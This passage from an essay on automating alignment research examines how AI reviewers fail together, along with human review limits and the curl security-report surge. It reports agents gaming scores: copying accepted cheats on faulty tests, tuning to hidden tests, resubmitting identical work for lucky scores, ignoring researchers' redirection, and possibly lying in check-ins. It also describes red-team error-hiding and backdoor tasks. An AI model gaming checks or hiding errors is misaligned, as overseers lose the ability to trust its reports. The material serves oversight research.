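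He is cautiously optimistic that people can get as far as an automated researcher matching top human experts without major conceptual advances, just as building an AI that can do physics need not require much new physics. The plan targets the premise that human judgement is flawed, since the experiments would show where it fails and what helps.

Bowkis and colleagues share the hope but object to the last step. Suppose a team trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the training may not help, and the team cannot check this directly because it has no reliable way to grade the new tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may similarly not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive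 further training on other tasks. Carlsmith could answer that experiments on increasingly hard gradable tasks are still evidence about the next step, which leaves disagreement over how far anyone can safely extend that evidence.

The last reply is that people can still understand what agents produce. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was a kind of reward hacking.

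This is evidence against the premise that training leaves hidden errors, at least in current agents. The evidence is limited because two papers are a small sample, and few teams could read every model call behind a thousand papers. Reviewers who share an agent's blind spot would also find nothing wrong. But as long as people can follow the work, they can keep testing their own judgement and may notice when it starts to fail.

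### Condensing the research and hiding errors in it

Irving and Pfau are still pursuing automation. They have joined the founding team of Resolution, an organisation that plans to use scale and automation to reach higher confidence in alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution also counts finding out why alignment is hard as a useful result.

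Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to reduce the amount of research people have to read, which they call compactification. At regular intervals, an agent replaces a large body of research with a few completely new pieces of work, designed to capture as much as possible of what can be learned from the research. A separate agent sees only the new pieces and tries to predict the original research's conclusions. Better predictions earn a higher score, and the team can train agents to raise that score. People read the new pieces closely. An overall safety assessment that rests on five results instead of 500 also has fewer connections for people to understand.

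The score measures faithfulness to the original research, not truth. If 500 papers share a false assumption, a good compactification will lead the second agent to the same false conclusions. The benefit would come from human readers, who are much more likely to question an assumption when it supports five results they have read carefully. But a compactification could leave the assumption unstated, because the second agent may take it for granted. Bowkis and colleagues propose the method as an idea for future research and do not test it.

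They also want a red team to instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while a blue team tries to find them with AI help. The aim is to learn which errors get past which kinds of review. To know the right answers, the teams could use tasks that are easy for an expert but hard for everyone else, or research completed after the model's training data ended. For the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on forecasts of events that depend on one another.

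Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran an experiment close to the red-team proposal, but with separate psychology papers. He planted ten errors in each of ten papers and gave the papers to several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. His first set of errors was too easy for the test to be useful, so he began to delete information as well as alter it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. All the systems together found 93.

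The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the details of its preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged anything as missing. The missed errors were far from a random sample of those he planted, as the argument about filters predicts, though seven is a small number and Litvak checked only some of the results by hand. A team can address this weakness by giving reviewers a list of what every report must contain. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a test closer to alignment, on 11 AI safety codebases that someone had deliberately sabotaged. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people with AI help did slightly worse.

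It is harder to estimate how many errors of each type real research contains. Litvak considers dividing the number of errors that reviewers find by their catch rate for that type. If reviewers catch 10% of missing disclosures and find three, there are probably about 30. The method fails for error types that reviewers never catch, because the count and the catch rate are both zero.

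## Do separate checks fail together?

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. The third view depends on this, because its supporters would send findings through several AI reviewers and replicators in turn. Supporters of the fourth view expect those checkers to miss the same kinds of errors.

In the example of 200 findings, an independent second screen removes 16 of the 20 flawed findings that passed the first and raises precision from 82% to 95%. If the second screen tends to miss the same flaws as the first, it might catch only 4 of the 20. It would still reject 9 of the 90 sound findings by mistake, so 81 of the remaining 97 would be sound. That is a precision of about 84%, hardly better than after one screen.

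### The cost of correlation

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns groups of AI validators, measures how closely two of them fail together with a correlation coefficient, ρ. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of flaws that each checker misses, and j the share that both miss. Then

ρ = (j − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

If the misses are independent, j equals m₁m₂ and ρ is 0. If two equally good checkers always miss the same flaws, ρ is 1. The two screens in the example each miss 20% of flaws, so the share of flaws that both miss is 4% plus 16% times ρ.

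| Correlation | Flawed findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 84% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, the second screen removes no flaws but still discards 9 sound findings, assuming its false alarms are independent of the first screen's.

Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose that 15 of the 100 flawed findings are invisible to every AI checker, and that each checker catches 94% of the rest. About 15 flawed findings get past two checkers, and about the same number get past five, but five checkers together reject 41 of the 100 sound findings. Precision therefore falls from 84% with two checkers to 80% with five.

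### Joint misses on planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. A new session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 54, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.3. In the example, two screens with that correlation would leave 9 flawed findings and give a precision of 90%.

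Two Claude sessions found 64 errors between them, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 85. But on the 145 errors that allow a fair comparison, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also used a program to match reviews to errors and did not check its matches by hand. The program compared keywords with Korean text, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

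With more models, the gap between expected and actual misses is much larger. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran one review system with six different models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors, and all six together caught 83.3%, missing 16.7%. If the models' misses had been independent, all six together would have missed less than 1%, and the best two together would have missed only 9%.

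Dong's test on faulty datasets gives a very different result. Of the 140 faults, 28 were missed by both his documentation-checking program and his AI auditor, compared with about 26 if the two had failed independently.

| Checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 36% | 43% |
| Six models in one review system (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.7% | 16.7% |
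| A program and an AI auditor (Dong) | 18% | 20% |

Models can miss the same errors even if they work differently, because some errors are harder to find than others. No reader will catch an error that leaves no trace in the paper. Dong's program and auditor may have failed more independently because they examined the data in different ways.

Top models can also make quite different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether long research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. The errors of three leading judges from different developers overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, judges of similar accuracy with independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%.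 So these judges shared more errors than chance would predict, but most of their errors were not shared.

Running one model several times removes only its random mistakes, so it can't help with an error that the model misses every time. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by the same judge stopped helping much after three to five. Litvak ran general-purpose models three times on his psychology papers, and the repeat runs found no additional planted errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), by contrast, adding reviews kept improving the detection of contradictions up to six reviews, the largest number tested, although the second usually helped most. These results are compatible if a reviewer notices some contradictions only on some readings.

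### The same mistakes, and approval for them

Besides missing the same errors, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

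More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different developers had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the exact rates may not apply to today's research agents.

Shared mistakes can make a model favour work like its own. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct when it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A model reviewing a related model's research is therefore more likely to approve its errors, and a reviewer less accurate than the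 model it reviews may reject sound findings.

### Agents that converge on one idea

The agents doing the research can also fail together. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas of nine agents into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. They measured how evenly the ideas were spread using Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, including self-training. When each agent had a different vague direction, the ideas stayed diverse, and the agents improved faster and reached a higher final score.

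When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific proposals before the work began, the pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it.

Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence among methods for the same alignment failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which all the agents read in a shared survey.

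In that project, convergence did not seem to hurt the agents' scores, which kept rising while the diversity of their ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not help. The agents also changed course together on jailbreaks, moving from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it worked better. An AI filter that accepted only novel methods raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. In the later Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

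Convergence on one technique may not matter much to a team that wants a high score, but it matters more when the team counts results as evidence. If a hundred sycophancy methods succeed and 98 of them use the same technique, a hidden flaw in that technique could undermine nearly all of them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become more alike by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told the agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the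 test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the team's earlier submissions. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to the sentence in the team's instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

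These rates show how quickly agents can stop being independent. If four agents work separately and each has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that all four cheat is about 1 in 40,000. If all four have seen an accepted cheat and each then has a 94% chance of cheating, the chance that all four cheat is 78%.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When a note in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A reviewer can therefore catch almost every bad submission and still leave them in the record, where they influence later agents. Those agents may have taken the cheat as permission, as an example of code that passes, or as both.

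In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate team experiment, the timing of the warning also mattered, with 20% of agents cheating after it if the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% if the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

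Vaid connects this result with a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues of cheating and whistleblowing in research swarms. Some agents in those swarms reported a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it from spreading. An honest agent's warning is of limited use if the system has already accepted the cheat.

Cheating carried over to a new problem when the agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

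Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, every task had a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The rates may therefore be much lower in ordinary research. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how well a model resists copying cheats may depend on the setting.

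Preventing agents from reading each other's work can make their research less effective. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a sycophancy run, the best method closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, although they tried each arrangement only once. A sensible compromise is to let authors share results but keep checkers from seeing each other's verdicts. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

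### Which remedies have evidence

Using different kinds of checks has the best support. Dong's program and auditor failed almost independently. Tools can also help a single model catch more errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same Claude model the same detailed instructions with and without tools, the tools raised its catch rate on astrophysics papers by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones. They made no clear difference on machine-learning papers, which had fewer numbers and equations to check. Testing on different data also helps. One of Wen and colleagues' methods fails on programming, which no number of repeats on chat data would have revealed.

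Using models from different developers helps, but doesn't guarantee that their checks will fail independently. In Song's data, reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Starting a new session without the earlier conversation did not seem to change which errors Claude found. The second model also has to be good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no better than another review by Claude. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another, so changing developer removes only a small part of the overlap. On one of those leaderboards, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking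 the two.

Assigned directions helped Wen's agents but not Chen's. The equivalent for reviewers is to assign each one a different type of flaw to look for. This seems worth trying because it takes almost no extra work, but it can't help with a flaw that no reviewer can recognise.

Replicating a result from a written description, without the code, keeps the author's bugs out of the second run, but the description must be complete. One of Chen and colleagues' monitors rejects write-ups that omit a detail needed to repeat the run. Even then, a replicator that is the same model as the author may fill any remaining gaps with the same mistaken choices. A failed replication is also weak evidence of a flaw, given the low success rates that Salunkhe and colleagues found.

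A replication is stronger evidence when it uses a different method. In August 2026, an Anthropic model proved that more than 66% of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that an independent proof later reached the same bound by a different method. A gap in one proof would probably not appear in the other.

Using people with different training is a plausible way to keep checks from failing together, but there is little direct evidence that it works. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those four, but it found three errors that the evaluator had missed. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the idea that people and models notice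 different things.

### Recording what findings share

A team can write down the dependencies it knows about in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a statement that may be true or false. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table that gives its probability of being true for every combination of true and false among the nodes that point to it.

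Suppose two findings about sycophancy both assume that a benchmark reflects how a model behaves with real users. The network has one node for the assumption, with an arrow to each finding. The team gives the assumption a 90% chance of being right. Each finding has a 90% chance of being sound if the assumption is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Each finding is then 82% likely to be sound (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), the same probability as after the first screen.

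The network matters when the team considers both findings together. If the findings were independent, the chance that both are flawed would be about 3%. Because they share an assumption, it is 9%. If a full check shows that the first finding is flawed, the probability that the assumption is right drops from 90% to 50%, and the probability that the second finding is sound also drops to 50%, although nobody has looked at it again. If the reviewer instead traces the flaw to a bug in the first finding's code, the team should add a node for that bug, and the second finding keeps most of its credibility.

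The network can also help reviewers decide what to check first. If 20 findings depend on the assumption that the benchmark reflects real use, checking that assumption changes how likely each finding is to be correct. The probability would rise to 90% if the assumption held up and fall to 10% if it didn't. One full check of the assumption may therefore be worth more than a full check of any one finding.

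The numbers in the tables are often guesses, and the network contains only the dependencies that someone thought to include. A team can add a node for an unknown shared flaw, but it has to guess the flaw's probability too. The team can replace some of these guesses with measurements by planting errors and counting how often two checkers miss the same one.

### A test that would settle it

The most useful measurement is the joint miss rate, the share of planted errors that every checker in a group misses. A team could plant 100 realistic errors in findings that have passed a full check, then give the same findings separately to two models from different developers, a replicator without the code, an ordinary program and a person from another field. The team would record which checkers caught each error.

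In the running example, two independent screens would both miss about 4 of the 100 errors, while two closely correlated screens would both miss about 16. The 95% confidence intervals for these joint miss rates are roughly 2% to 10% and 10% to 24%, so 100 errors are barely enough to tell the two cases apart. If the joint miss rate is close to the product of the separate rates, adding AI checkers is an easy way to improve precision, as proponents of the third view hope. If it is close to the best checker's miss rate, the other checkers add little and the team would do better to work on a different kind of check.

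The team should compare miss rates within each type of error, because differences in difficulty can look like shared blind spots. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and two checkers each miss 5% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. Each checker misses 40% overall. Multiplying the overall rates suggests that both will miss 16% of the errors, but both will miss about 28% even if their misses are independent within each type.

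Some of the data already exist. Zubeldia and colleagues gave eleven reviewers the same papers, which contained 357 planted errors, and gave a twelfth only the astrophysics half. They released the verdicts, so anyone can calculate how often everyone in a given group of reviewers missed the same error. The planted errors do not include missing controls or faulty interpretations, which are closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The fourth view also concerns errors that nobody would think to plant. To test for those, a team could give the same group of checkers the original versions of papers whose real errors surprised the researchers who eventually found them.

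## Can human reviewers keep up and judge well?

Some findings will reach people however well the automatic checks work, either because the checks passed them or because the checkers disagreed. People then need enough time to read these findings and good enough judgement for their reviews to be useful. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and biased judgement among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, along with the difficulty of verifying work that takes more expertise than the supervisor has.

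### Three tasks at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, reported how its automated alignment research had gone on three tasks. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scored every submission, a leaderboard showed the scores, and the agents could read one another's work. One run thus produces about as many findings as the team in the running example gets in a month, and that team's 400 reviewer hours are enough to review only a fifth of them.

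Arcadia's team tried to judge the runs by their scores, by surveying researchers and by reading transcripts. The best tool it found was the "check-in". The team copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what it is working on. A judge model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted, from 0 (the agent aims only for the score) to 100 (it aims only for the intended outcome). The team can also do this from the logs after a run ends.

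In one task, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in missing members. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's, and that another had stopped using the practice test and was tuning its work directly to the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result. None of this seems to have spoiled the run as a whole. Arcadia's team suspects that researchers who ask an AI to search the logs would also miss such behaviour, because they tell it to look for what they already expect.

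Another task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The test was too easy and the agents reached the top score almost at once, so they built harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat with one agent fewer went much the same way. Arcadia's team considers this its most successful run by far, but it was hard to verify because the agents came to describe their work in private shorthand. The title of one late submission included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2". A reviewer who starts from such a title has to reconstruct much of the project before judging the result.

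The last task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have spread to the AI safety researchers who use it. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky score. When the researchers asked for proper research instead, the agents stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different model and no interventions looked just as bad, and the researcher dismissed it, but the check-ins showed that it contained good work. After a restart, one agent with a fresh memory had gathered and analysed data from an online alignment forum, though it went back to trying to maximise its score as soon as it lost first place. The team admits that the task may have encouraged cheating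 by fixing the conclusion in advance.

The researchers' impressions were therefore too favourable in one run and too harsh in another, though two cases can't establish how often this happens. Agents may also lie in check-ins. One reader pointed out that what an agent expects the questioner to want shapes its answer to any direct question, and that asking whether it would behave differently without competition could itself change the answer. The submissions are better evidence because they record what the agent did. A low check-in score is most useful for deciding which part of that record to read.

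Wen and colleagues found that checking methods was much quicker than inventing them, but their agents' methods came with a score, so nobody had to read most of them. The work in Arcadia's blog post had no trustworthy score, and its backdoor test stopped distinguishing good methods from bad ones, so people had to examine the attempts themselves.

### Security reports to curl

Open-source software has a longer record of AI-assisted submissions overloading the people who check them. curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations, and a small team assesses every security report about it. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the strain in *The pressure* (2026), one of a series of posts covering two very different surges in these reports.

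| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 2024 is the baseline | Over 15% |
| 2025 | At least double 2024 | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Four to five times 2024, more than one a day | About 15% |
| One batch in November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

In 2025 the problem was fabricated reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that made up the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. At the end of January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports, which had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 for just over $100,000. The number of reports dropped sharply for a few weeks.

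Then it came back, and this time most of the reports were good. By April the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15% or 16%, according to a summary of a post by Stenberg in *High-Quality Chaos*. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that a high volume of high-quality reports was a much harder problem.

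The figures support his claim. In 2025 the team read more than 20 reports for every real vulnerability. By spring 2026 it read only six or seven, but it received twice as many reports, so it had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. Each one needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced the flaw, and a public advisory. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Better agents would put an alignment team in a similar position, because a sound finding creates more work than an obviously bad one, which a reviewer can discard in minutes.

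It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from ending the rewards, since the two happened within months of each other. Experience at other projects suggests that the models mattered. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that more than twenty open-source projects had told him of a similar rise in reports of decent quality, though he called his poll "totally unscientific".

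The remaining errors in the November batch were mostly real bugs reported as vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which scans open-source code for flaws as a free service, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why it confirmed only five of the 41 real problems.

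An experiment can similarly produce a real effect that the write-up exaggerates. A screen that checks only whether the effect exists would pass most such findings, and people would still have to decide how much each one matters. That takes time even when the list is short. In May, a report by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities in curl as "confirmed", and the curl team spent several hours reducing them to one.

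Reading findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

curl's maintainers have responded by limiting what reaches them. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help to assess them, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) explains how to join in. Over 90% of past submissions were below the grades that remain private. The change does not reduce the work per report, as Stenberg admits, and it gives attackers a slightly longer time to exploit minor flaws. He accepts this because the team was close to breaking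 down.

A Linux Foundation survey suggests that adding people may not be enough. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that 234 contributors and maintainers estimated about one in four code submissions to be low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout had become the maintainers' top concern. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet submissions. However, the survey question groups low-quality code with AI-generated code, which can be good.

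A laboratory has one big advantage over the curl project because it decides how many agents to run. It can stop them when the review queue gets too long, although a competitor may not stop its own.

### More untested ideas in science

Scientists report a milder version of the same problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 researchers, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

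These are the scientists' own impressions, but usage records are consistent with them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests, though more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

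### How often experts agree

More hours help only if reviewers can tell good work from bad. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* using research proposals, the kind of work about which measurement can settle the least. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them, with four reviewing each proposal. They scored proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

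Baig and colleagues then looked at which of two proposals a researcher preferred, and how often researchers from the other discussion pair preferred the same one.

| Preferences counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

On their own, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and neither filter had much effect without the other. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so its lead over the 59% could be due to chance.

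Low agreement does not mean that everyone was guessing. Suppose one proposal really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% then means each researcher is right 62% of the time, and 68% means each is right 80% of the time. If researchers share biases, their accuracy is lower than these figures, because some of their agreement comes from making the same mistakes.

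Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Talking can fix these problems, but two careful reviewers could go on disagreeing indefinitely over two other causes. Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new settings, accounted for 23% of disagreements, and different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility accounted for another 21%.

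The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to review 15 proposals alone and another 60 to discuss them. One reader of the study objected that nobody can form a considered opinion in that time. The objection is fair if the question is how good expert judgement can be, but ten minutes is realistic for triage, since even at that pace a reviewer would need 33 hours to get through 200 findings.

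For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge can see differences that experts find large, but not whether the experts are right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

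### Whether models could judge instead

Models could take over much of the reading if they shared the experts' preferences, but so far they do not. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the 92 pairs, at 60%, and every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, a score can be off by about ten points either way, so the exact ranking means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but also scored near chance here, so strength on those tests did not carry over to judging proposals.

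The models failed partly because of how they judged pairs that answered the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. They gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to ignore directness, but the models mostly did not follow them. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

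The comparison between models and people is also uneven, because the researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models did not. When a reader raised this, a team member agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Researchers working alone agreed on only 53% of comparisons, but that figure includes the close calls that the benchmark leaves out, so it does not show that a lone expert is as bad as a model.

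A much larger study in other sciences, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), also found a gap. In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers, and AI judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading general models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Training on human ratings can therefore close much of the gap, but the judge will also learn the raters' biases. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new.

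Another test covered some of the planning that a good reviewer does when looking for missing experiments. Seven models were shown only the main result of each of four alignment papers from 2026 and had up to 64 attempts to guess the follow-up experiments. An AI judge counted a guess only if it varied the same thing in the same way as the real experiment. For one paper, the models together found all eight hidden experiments. For another, they found two of seven, and none of them proposed the training technique used in the other five. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers.

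This is weak evidence about judgement. A model that proposed a good experiment the authors had not run got no credit for it. The sample was four papers, results varied a lot between runs, and one of the models being tested was also the judge. The first version also reported that two models had memorised one of the papers, until a reader pointed out that one of those models came out before the paper did. The designers admitted that their memory test was poor and that they had the models' training dates wrong. The finding that still holds is that some papers are much harder to anticipate than others, for every model tested.

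### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and this half scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

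Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

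An automated aid can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants in a simulated flight task had an aid that was usually but not always reliable. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and did worse overall than participants who had no aid.

Nobody in these studies was reviewing research, where readers have more time and expect to find faults. But someone who reviews findings after an AI screen is in a similar position, because the AI has already approved every finding they see, and any remaining flaws are ones it missed. Suppose a reviewer would catch 12 of the 20 flawed findings that pass the first screen in the running example. If the screen's approval made the reviewer half as likely to notice a flaw, they would catch only 6, leaving 14 flawed findings instead of 8 after the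 same hours of review.

As a precaution, reviewers can write down a verdict before they see the AI's, then use its objections to look again, leaving a record of any change of mind. This takes a little longer, but it also lets the team measure how often people and the screen miss the same flaws, which it needs to know anyway.

### Organising the reviewers' time

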